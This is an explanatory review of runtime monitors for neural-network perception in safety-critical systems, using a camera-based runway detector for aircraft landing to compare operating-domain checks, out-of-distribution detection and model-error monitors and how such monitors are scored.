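# Runtime Monitors for Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems: Operating Conditions, Unfamiliar Inputs and Model Errors

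## What a runtime monitor does and why learned components need one

A runtime monitor is a separate component that observes another part of a system in operation and accepts or rejects that part's inputs or outputs. Safety engineers have long attached monitors to robots and vehicles, but monitoring learned components is a newer problem. A learned component, or model, is a part whose behaviour comes from data, and it is usually a neural network. Cars and drones use such networks to interpret camera images, and aircraft makers are testing them. A misread image can cause a crash. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the monitors for these models into three kinds: those that check the operating conditions, those that reject inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for signs of error in the model's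 internal states or outputs. Its test case is a network that finds a runway in a camera image.

### One image, from camera to autopilot

A camera-based landing system estimates an aircraft's position from images of the runway. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) presents it as a backup for when jamming or an outage disables GPS or the instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide aircraft down to equipped runways. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* (Acubed) adds that an aircraft meant to land almost anywhere cannot rely on every airport having navigation equipment.

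A camera on an aircraft approaching a runway might take a square image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from several kilometres out. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) adopts a three-stage design for its open collection of simulated runway images. First, a neural network draws a bounding box around the runway. The software crops the image to that box, and a second stage locates the runway's four corners. The last stage, which needs no learning, uses the known ground coordinates of the corners to solve for the camera position from which they would appear where the second stage placed them. Theau and Ducoffe use a single network to find both the box and the corners. It returns a list of candidate runways, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Their software drops every candidate below a threshold (0.25 in their tests) and passes on the one with the highest score.

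*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) outlines, for the US Federal Aviation Administration, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings supply the images, a network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance and heading relative to the centre line, and the flight management system and autopilot steer by those estimates.

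Small errors at the start of such a chain grow as they pass through it. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. As a result, according to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a corner error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. In a test on 1,000 images, Theau and Ducoffe found that the standard solver's median position error rose from about 70 metres with the true corner positions to about 201 metres with the corners their network predicted.

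A monitor can interrupt this chain at several places, which Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) compare in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. A monitor in front of the model checks the image, or data such as the aircraft's position, and can reject a fogged frame before the network runs. Because it does not depend on the model, it is easier to build and replace, but it gives little warning of which frames that particular network will misread.

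A monitor inside the model reads the values the network computes on the way to its answer. These values contain much information, but researchers have no settled guidance on which ones to read, and the best choice varies by dataset.

A monitor placed after the model checks the output that the rest of the system is about to act on, but it has less detail to work with. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. It rejects a set of runway corners that does not fit the runway's known shape, using a method adapted from the one satellite-navigation receivers use to reject faulty signals.

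Finally, a monitor can use its own sensors, such as a second camera or a laser scanner, and compare their readings with the model's output. This works well for geometry but poorly for meaning, because a laser scan can confirm that an object stands ten metres ahead but not what a road sign says. Instead of using a separate monitor, developers can also train the model itself to abstain when in doubt, but they must then retrain the whole model whenever they change the abstention rule. As Valentin, Bruvik and their co-authors read its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation to be monitored.

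### The classical recipe

The method for designing monitors comes from dependability engineering, the study of how systems keep delivering correct service when parts of them go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defined the field's standard terms. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error. For example, if developers trained a runway-detection network without any images of snow-covered runways, that gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant until winter. When the network then misplaces a corner of a snowy runway, the wrong coordinates are an error inside the aircraft. If the autopilot follows them to the wrong spot, the aircraft has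 failed. Many errors never cause a failure, and preventing them from doing so is called *fault tolerance*, which includes the use of monitors.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a working group of French aerospace, rail and car specialists, that machine-learning researchers use the word "error" differently. In learning theory, it means a distance between the function that training produced and the function that the developers wanted. Below, a model error is a wrong output.

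The design of a classical monitor starts from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which a system could do harm. For a mobile robot in a factory, the analysis yields the objective that the robot must not collide with a person. The engineer then translates this objective into quantities that sensors can measure. In the translation given by Ferreira and colleagues, the monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. A robot moving at speed $v$ and decelerating at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, which is 1 metre at a speed of 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At that speed, the monitor applies the brakes when the laser detects an obstacle within 1 metre plus a margin for sensor delay and measurement error.

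*SMOF*, by Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, turns this reasoning into a full procedure. It starts with the hazard analysis, places safety margins around the dangerous states, and then generates the rules automatically using formal verification, a mathematical check of every state in a model of the system. LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory behind the method, reports on its page *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* that its researchers have applied it to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. The laboratory adds that when the procedure finds no acceptable set of rules, the reason is often the requirement that the robot remain able to do its work.

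Avižienis and colleagues define *safety* as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and *availability* as readiness for correct service. A robot that never moves is safe but has no availability. A monitor can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* rejects a correct output and reduces availability, while a *missed error* lets a wrong output through and reduces safety. Making the monitor stricter usually reduces missed errors but increases false alarms.

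The braking rule has two other advantages. It takes two measurements, so an engineer can read it, compare it with the hazard and test it over its whole range. The measurements come from a laser and a speed sensor, which don't depend on the software that plans the robot's movements.

### Why the recipe fails for a network that reads images

The method is already hard to apply to emergency braking in a car. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle ahead, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish the two. Braking fully for every object would make the car almost unusable. The camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but no rule over raw pixel values will extract it. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitor has to watch the network that finds the pedestrians, and that its rules must be expressed in terms of that network's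 inputs, internal values or outputs.

Such rules need a standard to check against, and nobody has written down what a runway looks like from every angle in every light. Acubed's engineers chose neural networks for this reason, since they consider hand-written vision rules too brittle outside controlled surroundings. Developers instead use *supervised learning*, in which they take images labelled with the correct answers and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. They use *training data* to set the numbers, *validation data* to guide choices during development, such as the confidence threshold, and held-back *test data* to estimate how well the finished model works. Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, validated it on 1,458 images of 5 others, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 more. They kept each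 runway within a single set because pictures of the same runway are so alike that sharing them between sets would make the model seem more accurate than it is.

A good test score is weaker evidence than aviation normally accepts. The industry's target is at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, and Valentin, Bruvik and their co-authors attribute its safety record to specifying and understanding every step of a component. A neural network has no such steps to trace. According to DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. This limitation is greater for large inputs such as images. One colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than three million numbers, so any test set covers only a tiny fraction of the images the camera might deliver.

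An engineer cannot easily write the missing rule in terms of the network's internal values. A neural network is a stack of *layers*, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The intermediate numbers, or *features*, respond to patterns in the image that helped to reduce mistakes during training, but they come without labels. A rule such as "neuron 212 exceeds 0.7" therefore has no meaning in a hazard analysis, unlike "the obstacle is closer than the braking distance". Dario and colleagues judge rules about individual neurons to be uninformative for system safety. The usual alternative is a data-driven monitor, which learns statistically what the inputs, features or outputs look like in normal operation and flags departures. Such a monitor lacks much of the braking rule's appeal because it is also a product of training data, and someone has to argue for its reliability too.

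The robot's monitor also had an independent view of the obstacle. Much camera work has no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so an independent check tends to come from another network with its own weaknesses. GPS could check a camera-based landing system, but that system is partly meant for times when GPS is unavailable. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, note that the correct answer is often unavailable at runtime, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs.

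The nearest indirect sign is the model's own confidence, and it can mislead badly. The last layer before a classifier's output produces one raw score for each possible answer, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits are 4 for "runway" and 1 for "road", the softmax score for "runway" is 0.95. Logits of −6 and −9 give the same score because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The formula rescales the logits but does not measure whether the image resembles the training data. Ferreira and colleagues therefore warn against reading softmax scores as probabilities and report that the scores are often too high.

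Corner-finding networks use softmax differently. The one in the 2026 paper by Valentin and colleagues divides the image into 256 patches, computes a logit for each, and takes the softmax-weighted average of the patch centres as the position of the corner. This average always exists, so the network returns four corners even for a picture of open sea. The 2025 network from the same Stanford group also predicts the likely size of its own errors. These predictions matched the actual errors well on the group's runway images, but the researchers added the geometric check because, on unfamiliar images, the network may predict very small errors when its actual errors are severe.

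### Three research traditions

Separate groups of researchers have approached the problem in three ways. Automotive safety engineers asked where and when an automated vehicle should operate, and called the specified conditions its *operational design domain* (ODD). EASA later adapted the idea for aviation. Machine-learning researchers asked whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and their work grew into the large field of *out-of-distribution* (OOD) detection. A smaller line of work tried to predict directly when a given model's answer is wrong.

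Dario and colleagues attribute the long separation to differences in concepts and scope, because safety engineers think about a whole vehicle and its surroundings while machine-learning researchers think about a model and its data. Everyday research practice probably helped to keep the two groups apart. An engineer can write limits on altitude and weather without access to the network, and a researcher can test a new OOD detector without a vehicle. Ferreira and colleagues describe a common test that combines two public image collections with different contents and scores how well the detector tells them apart. Neither task requires checking whether the model's answer was wrong. Most detectors in this literature also handle image classification, where the model picks one label for a whole picture, and few handle object detection, the runway network's task.

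The split left gaps on both sides. Checks on operating conditions can miss errors that the model makes well within those conditions. Most studies of detectors cover how to raise an alarm but give little guidance on what the vehicle should do next, whereas the factory robot's rule included applying the brakes. The term "OOD detector" has also come to be used loosely. Inventors apply it to many methods that read the model's internal values or outputs, so an alarm alone doesn't show whether the image is strange or the model has misread an ordinary one.

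## Three regions of the input space and three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues describe the ideas of all three research traditions in terms of the *input space* $\mathcal{X}$, the set of every input the model could receive. They do this to distinguish a strange image from an ordinary one that the model misreads. For a runway detector, the input space contains every possible camera image, including clear approaches, fogged frames and pictures of open sea. Each tradition defines a region of this space, and each kind of monitor checks for inputs outside one of these regions.

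### The regions

Engineers usually write an ODD in terms of conditions such as weather or the aircraft's distance from the runway, not pixels. Dario and colleagues therefore project it onto the input space. The projected ODD, here called $\mathcal{O}$, is the set of all images that comply with the specified conditions. An image alone does not always show whether it belongs to $\mathcal{O}$. A runway seen from 4 kilometres looks much like a runway half as long and half as wide seen from 2 kilometres, so a check on distance also needs the aircraft's position.

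The *in-distribution* region, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$, contains all inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers usually assume that this includes the test data. The region's boundary is vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. A trained classifier labelled 93.7% of the original test photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when the researchers doubled the brightness, 55.2% when they tripled it and 37.9% when they quadrupled it. These figures don't show where the photographs leave the distribution. The researchers argue that, on a strict reading, only the training images are certainly inside it.

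The *model scope*, $\mathcal{D}_f$, is the set of inputs on which one particular model $f$ is correct. Dario and colleagues take the definition from Guérin and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. For an object detector, "equal" needs a tolerance. The runway study accepts a predicted box if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover. A lower threshold would enlarge the model scope without changing the network. The definition is exact once the tolerance is fixed, but nobody can determine the region's boundaries, because that would require the correct answer for every possible image.

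The ODD depends on a specification, the in-distribution region on the training data, and the model scope on the trained network. If developers train a second network on the same images, the ODD and the in-distribution region stay the same, but the model scope changes. The developers could keep their ODD and OOD monitors but would have to refit or at least recheck the OMS monitor.

### From regions to data threats

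Dario and colleagues wanted to connect monitoring to the faults of dependability engineering, but most faults have no obvious place in the input space. Developers may know that their training set contains few coastal airports without knowing which coastal images the network will misread. The framework therefore uses *data threats*, which are inputs that have the potential to make the model fail:

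| Data threat | Region | Example for a runway detector | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD violation | $\mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{O}$ | An image taken from beyond the maximum approach distance | ODD |
| OOD threat | $\mathcal{O} \setminus \mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ | An image from a permitted approach, with camera noise that no training image had | OOD |
| In-distribution error | $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f$ | An ordinary image in which the network misplaces the runway | OMS |

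The symbol $\setminus$ means "without", so $\mathcal{O} \setminus \mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ is the part of the ODD that the training distribution does not cover. No image can belong to two rows of the table, because the framework places $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ inside $\mathcal{O}$. An image belongs to no row only if it lies in both $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_f$, which means that it resembles the training data and the model gets it right.

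The model may cope with an ODD violation or an OOD threat without harm, but an in-distribution error is always a wrong output. Such errors often can't be explained, although Dario and colleagues name one source, the *adversarial attack*, in which someone alters an image imperceptibly so that the network gives a wrong output. Guérin and colleagues had instead listed adversarial images as a kind of OOD data, so the boundary between the categories depends on who defines them.

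Each kind of monitor addresses a different threat. ODD and OOD monitors can act before the model runs, but an OMS monitor can act only after the model has at least partly processed the image.

### What the tidy map leaves out

Dario and colleagues chose to draw the in-distribution region inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend collecting training data to represent an ODD specified beforehand. They acknowledge that in theory the two regions need not be related, and that training data can lie outside the ODD. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the runway collection lay inside the ODD, and the researchers removed the other 36% before training. An OOD monitor fitted to the full set would have learned to accept images like the ones they removed.

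They also draw the model scope inside the ODD. A model can be right outside its ODD, but they leave out such cases because those images should never reach the model. The formula for $\mathcal{D}_f$ contains no such restriction. The drawing therefore hides the fact that an ODD monitor discards some correct outputs.

A third difficulty is that, in practice, the category of an image can depend on which parts of the ODD the system can check. The written ODD for the runway detector requires clear daylight and excludes fog and rain, so a foggy image violates it. However, the simulated images came without weather data, so the ODD monitor in the experiment checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, and the researchers used artificially fogged images to test the OOD monitor.

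Some failures do not depend on where the input lies in the input space. A memory fault can corrupt the network's arithmetic while it processes an ordinary image, and inspecting the image would not reveal the fault. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a monitor for such silent errors by Geissler and co-authors. It summarises the spread of values in the network's layers and uses decision trees to detect abnormal patterns. Under the framework this is an OMS monitor, and neither of the other two kinds could replace it here.

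### Covariate shift, semantic shift and novelty

OOD threats take several forms. A *covariate shift* changes how the input looks but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Fog, low sun and sensor noise do this to a picture of a runway. A *semantic shift* changes the content of the scene, but authors disagree about how much the term covers.

Dario and colleagues count new classes of object, new attributes of known classes, and unusual interactions between objects as semantic shift. Ferreira and colleagues call new classes *novelty*, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network was trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with no "dog" class. They reserve "semantic shift" for known classes in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when the detector saw only summer clothes in training. Guérin and colleagues use novelty and covariate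 shift but have no separate category for semantic shift. *Trust Your Generator* (2024), which adopts their definition of model scope, uses "semantic shift" for any content new to the domain. Its test images for semantic shift include handwritten digits, clothing and textures shown to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

The difference affects test results. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list is always wrong about an object missing from the list, so a monitor that rejects a novel object always rejects an error. As Guérin and colleagues point out, no such input is both unfamiliar and correctly classified. The network may well recognise the pedestrian in a winter coat, however, and rejecting that input would then discard a correct prediction. A test set made up entirely of new classes therefore makes an OOD monitor seem to reject fewer correct predictions than it would on the road.

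Object detectors complicate this further because they do not have to report every object. For example, a runway detector shown a ship is correct if it reports no runway.

The distinction also affects how the system should respond to an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues observe that a backup sensor or noise removal can help with some covariate shifts but not with a semantic shift. They add that the system should not count on getting a better estimate of the right answer after a novelty alarm.

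*Trust Your Generator* also makes covariate shift depend on the model. For its test set, the researchers blurred, brightened, rotated or added noise to images until the classifier failed on them, so the classifier gets every shifted image wrong. Researchers can use such a set to measure how many errors a monitor catches, but not how often it rejects shifted images that the classifier still gets right, because the set contains none.

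### A count with 1,000 images

Suppose that a camera delivers 1,000 images. Of these, 100 lie outside the ODD, and the model gets 60 of them wrong. Another 150 lie inside the ODD but are out of distribution, with 45 errors. The remaining 750 are in-distribution, with 75 errors. The model thus makes 180 errors and gives 820 correct outputs. A "perfect" monitor below is one that recognises its own threat without mistakes:

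| Perfect monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct outputs lost | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 100 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| OOD | 150 | 45 | 105 | 135 |
| ODD and OOD | 250 | 105 | 145 | 75 |
| OMS | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 325 | 180 | 145 | 0 |

The OOD row follows the 2026 definition, in which OOD threats lie inside the ODD. Under Guérin and colleagues' older definition, a perfect OOD monitor rejects everything outside $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$. If $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ lies inside the ODD, this monitor rejects all 250 unfamiliar images by itself.

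The drawing does not show the 40 correct outputs outside the ODD, but they count in the runway study's scoring, which penalizes the rejection of any correct output, whether the image came from inside or outside the ODD.

Even perfect ODD and OOD monitors miss the 75 in-distribution errors, and they discard more correct outputs than wrong ones. A perfect OMS monitor catches all 180 errors and discards no correct outputs. Adding the other two would catch no more errors and would discard 145 correct outputs. On these figures, there seems to be no reason to build ODD or OOD monitors.

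Nobody can build a perfect OMS monitor, because the system has no correct answers to check against at runtime. A real OMS monitor infers errors from numbers that the model produced. Dario and colleagues argue that whatever disturbs the model can therefore disturb the monitor too. In their runway experiment, the OMS monitor caught a smaller share of the errors on many heavily corrupted images. They conclude that clearly unfamiliar images should be filtered out first, so that the OMS monitor can make finer judgements about the rest.

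Suppose a real OMS monitor catches 60% of in-distribution errors but only 20% of the errors on other images. Alone, it catches 45 + 9 + 12 = 66 of the 180 errors. Adding perfect ODD and OOD monitors in front of it raises the total to 150. This catches 84 more errors but means rejecting up to 145 correct outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is compared with an unnecessary aborted landing.

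Another advantage of ODD monitors, which error counts don't measure, is that they mostly apply explicit rules that engineers can verify and certification authorities can examine. OOD monitors are more of a precaution. They reject an unfamiliar image whether or not the model would have handled it correctly, because the developers have less reason to trust the model on such images. This is reasonable when unfamiliar images are rare, but if they are common and the model handles most of them well, the monitor needlessly rejects many images.

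Guérin and colleagues had been more critical of OOD detection, calling it a stand-in for the real task, error detection. They argued that researchers should measure error detection directly, since they can do so on any labelled test set. This argument concerns how to score a monitor, so it still allows monitors that read only the input, provided that they are shown to catch errors.

### Sorting monitors by what they read

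The framework classifies existing methods by the data they read. A monitor that reads only the model's input, or data from additional sensors, is an ODD or OOD monitor. A monitor that reads any value the model produces, in an intermediate layer or as the final output, is an OMS monitor.

The rule addresses the ambiguity that arises because a network's internal values may look abnormal either when the image is unfamiliar or when the network made an error on a familiar one. An alarm based only on the image does not have this ambiguity, but it does not show whether the model's answer was wrong.

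The rule moves most published "OOD detectors" into the OMS category. Dario and colleagues sort OMS methods into four families, and well-known OOD detectors fill much of the first two:

- *Feature-based* methods record the internal values that accompany normal or correct predictions and flag departures from them. Examples are monitors that enclose these values in boxes, and monitors that measure the distance from a new image's features to those of the training images.
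- *Confidence-score* methods set a threshold on a score computed from the model's outputs. The simplest uses the largest softmax score. The energy score, ODIN and ReAct are refinements of this approach.
- *Uncertainty-based* methods estimate uncertainty by other means, for example from the disagreement among several networks.
- *Consistency-based* methods check whether predictions make sense, for instance whether a detected object flickers in and out of view.

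The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues indicates roughly how many methods change category. Of the 16 monitors it tabulates, eight have OOD inputs among their stated targets. Only one of the eight, an autoencoder, works from the image alone. The other seven read hidden-layer values, outputs or other signals from a classifier.

The 2026 framework uses OOD and OMS as labels for the monitors themselves. In the 2022 paper, which Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet also worked on, they were "evaluation settings and not monitoring approaches per se", so the same monitor could be tested in either setting. For example, the largest softmax score could be tested on whether it separates CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers, or on whether it separates right answers from wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both kinds of test for that score in 2017.

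The 2026 paper's literature review still takes the older view that OOD and OMS techniques differ mainly in their objective and evaluation. Later, the paper adds the rule about signals and requires researchers to judge OMS monitors by whether the model was correct. But the runway experiment scores all three monitors by the errors they catch, so the second requirement no longer distinguishes OMS monitors from the others, and the main way to classify a monitor is by the signals it uses.

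### Where the rule strains

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. One trained on runway images will usually reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error can serve as an alarm. The autoencoder may be trained on the same images as the runway detector, but it uses nothing the detector produces, so the rule classifies it as an OOD monitor. That seems right, but Ferreira and colleagues caution that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder may therefore accurately reconstruct an image that the detector cannot handle.

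A monitor can also pass the image through a second, ready-made network and compare the resulting features with those of the training images. This is also an OOD monitor, because the features come from the monitor's own network. But the monitored model may have been built from that same network. Valentin and colleagues built their corner-finding model on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and trained it further on runway images in small steps to limit changes to its existing features. A monitor that reads this model's features is an OMS monitor, while one that reads an untouched copy of DINOv2 running beside it is an OOD monitor. The two might well agree on many images, so the categories are closer than their names suggest. The distinction still matters because only the OMS monitor can detect a fault introduced by the extra training.

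Failure predictors are harder to classify. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes several that take only the camera image as input but learn from the model's past successes and failures. One of them, *alert*, by Zhang and co-authors, uses general features of an image to predict how accurately a vision system will process it. Daftry and co-authors adapted it to predict when a small drone would fail to navigate safely. Because such monitors read only inputs, the rule groups them with ODD and OOD monitors. But they are meant to approximate the boundary of the model scope, which is the task of an OMS monitor, rather than to estimate whether an image resembles the training data.

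Another system in the same survey, by Gurau and co-authors, uses a pedestrian detector's performance on earlier visits to a location to decide whether the robot may operate autonomously there. It restricts operation by location, as an ODD monitor might, but bases the restriction on the model's own performance. Such monitors fall into one category by the signal they read and another by the threat they address, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them.

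Monitors that use extra sensors are easier to classify. A laser scanner that measures visibility can serve an ODD monitor. In a design by Zhou and co-authors, the monitor compares the laser scan with the stretch of road that the model has marked in the image, so it reads the model's output and is an OMS monitor. Mixed designs, which use both the input and data from inside the model, are also OMS monitors. *Trust Your Generator* describes a monitor that reads the original image, the classifier's internal features, and a synthetic image generated from those features. Because it combines all three, its alarm has the ambiguity that the rule was meant to remove from OOD monitoring.

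ODD and OOD monitors can also read the same signal, such as brightness, so the signal doesn't distinguish them. The runway study's OOD monitor learns the usual range of brightness from training images. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, monitor brightness and blur for a network that inspects welds at a Renault plant. They present the permitted ranges as a projection of the ODD, but call images outside them "out-of-distribution". They set the ranges by testing where the network's performance dropped sharply, so their single limit on brightness involves the ODD, the distribution and the model scope. Under the 2026 framework, a monitor is an ODD monitor if its limit comes from the specification and an OOD monitor if its limit comes from the spread of the training data. A limit taken from the model's test performance fits neither description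 well.

### Rival classifications

Earlier and parallel surveys classify the same methods differently. Rahman and colleagues first sort them by whether a monitor bases its verdict on past experience, inconsistencies during operation, or estimates of uncertainty and confidence. They place OOD detection in the last category. They sort the same papers again by whether the monitor examines inputs, internal activations or outputs. Finally, they call a monitor *explicit* if it learned from examples of the model's successes and failures, and *implicit* if it did not.

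Ferreira and colleagues distinguish *internal* mechanisms, which developers build into the model, from *external* monitors, which are separate from it, and subdivide the external monitors by the signal they use. Schotschneider and colleagues consider only external monitors that leave the model unchanged and group them by whether they monitor inputs, internal representations, outputs or some combination. The following table compares where four methods fall in these classifications. Monte Carlo dropout, in the third row, runs the network several times with some neurons randomly switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

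| Method | Rahman and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues | Schotschneider and colleagues | Dario and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder applied to the image | Uncertainty and confidence; input | External; input | Input | OOD |
| Boxes around hidden-layer values | Inconsistency; activations | External; internal representation | Internal representation | OMS, feature-based |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Uncertainty and confidence; output | Internal | Output | OMS, uncertainty-based |
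| Failure predictor that reads only images | Past experience; input; explicit | External; input | Outside the survey's stated scope | OOD by signal, OMS by aim |

Rahman and colleagues' scheme handles the failure predictor best, because it records the monitor's inputs separately from what the monitor was trained on. The scheme is less useful to a safety engineer who starts from a hazard and wants to know which monitor addresses it.

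Dario and colleagues write for that engineer, and their framework ties each monitor to a threat. Ferreira and colleagues had deliberately avoided this because, in their view, many detection mechanisms are generic and can work against several threats. They considered it clearer to classify monitors by their position in the system. The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues offers some support for this view. It uses ticks to rate how far each group of methods addresses in-distribution errors, OOD errors and adversarial attacks. Every group receives at least one tick for every problem, and monitors of internal representations receive the most for OOD errors. The ticks summarise a small body of publications and do not measure performance, but they are not evidence that each problem has one natural monitor. This is compatible with the 2026 framework, in which OMS monitors can also catch dangerous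 OOD inputs. The framework's pairing of threats and monitors is best read as a way designers may choose to divide the work.

Sorting by signal also has borderline cases. Schotschneider and colleagues list a monitor by Liu and co-authors under inputs. It measures how far an image can change before the network's answer might change, and treats a small distance as a sign of an adversarial attack. That distance describes the network's behaviour around the image, so the monitor would be an OMS monitor under the rule of Dario and colleagues.

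Researchers use these terms differently, even within runway research. Valentin and colleagues call an image "out-of-model-scope" when the network's internal representation lacks the features the task needs, such as runway edges and markings, whereas Guérin and colleagues call it out of scope when the network's answer is wrong. A network could find all the right features and still misplace a corner, so the image would be in scope under the first definition but out of scope under the second. Valentin and colleagues also place OOD detection on the output side. Their example is disagreement among several models, which Dario and colleagues would call OMS monitoring.

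Kaakai and Raffi give time more prominence than the other schemes do, dividing monitoring into the present, the near past and the near future. A present-time monitor checks the current input or output against its limits, a near-past monitor looks for patterns such as oscillation over recent readings, and a near-future monitor extrapolates a trend to warn that a limit is about to be crossed. They reason that a well-designed system should survive one wrong output, so persistent errors are the greater danger. By contrast, the 2026 map assigns each image to a region separately, and the runway experiment treats images as independent. Consistency-based monitors already compare images over time, since a runway that flickers in and out of view over ten frames may look normal in each of them.

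## How a monitor is scored

Researchers score a monitor by running it on a test set and comparing its decisions with labels that mark the inputs it should reject. The labels can mark either unfamiliar inputs or inputs the model gets wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) applies the same formula to both tasks and changes only the labels. Below, a "bad" input is one that the chosen labels mark for rejection.

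### The usual detection measures

The imperfect OMS monitor in the 1,000-image example caught 66 of the model's 180 errors. Suppose that it also rejected 41 of the 820 correct outputs:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 66 | 114 | 180 |
| Correct output | 41 | 779 | 820 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

*Recall*, or the detection rate, is the share of bad inputs that the monitor rejects, here 66 out of 180, or 37%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good inputs that it rejects, 41 out of 820, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct, 66 out of 107, or 62%. None of these measures is enough on its own. A monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 100%, and one that raises a single correct alarm has a precision of 100%. Accuracy is even less informative. This monitor is correct on 84.5% of the images, but one that never raised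 an alarm would be correct on 82%.

All these figures depend on a threshold. Most monitors compute a score for each input and reject the input if the score is too high. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the *AUROC*. If $S^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen bad input and $S^-$ that of a good one, then, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it,

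$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every bad input scores higher than every good one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not show how far apart the scores are. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary detectors with perfect AUROC. One leaves a wide gap between the scores of good and bad inputs, so many thresholds would work. The other leaves almost no gap, so a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many mistakes. AUROC also does not account for how common bad inputs are or how serious each kind of mistake is.

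Another common measure, *FPR95*, is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the monitor detects 95% of bad inputs. It describes one usable setting but does not show which 5% of bad inputs the monitor misses. The name is also ambiguous, because some researchers treat good inputs as the "positive" class. Their FPR95 is the share of bad inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of good ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* uses this version. Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors point out that the two are different measures and that readers cannot compare them.

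### Setting the threshold

Researchers running a benchmark can set the threshold afterwards, using the bad inputs in the test set, but developers of a real system have to fix it beforehand, without knowing which bad inputs will arrive. They can do this using only good inputs, by scoring a held-back set and placing the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. The false-alarm rate will then be about 5% as long as good inputs in operation resemble the held-back ones, but this method does not guarantee any particular recall.

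Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how much recall can vary. They set the threshold of ODIN, a detector based on softmax scores, so that it rejected 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. It then missed 4.3% of TinyImageNet's images of everyday objects and 11.4% of LSUN's images of scenes. It missed 50.9% of the images of house numbers, although its AUROC for them was 89.9%. Another detector, SNGP, missed only 5% of the house numbers at the same false-alarm rate, so they were not inherently hard to detect.

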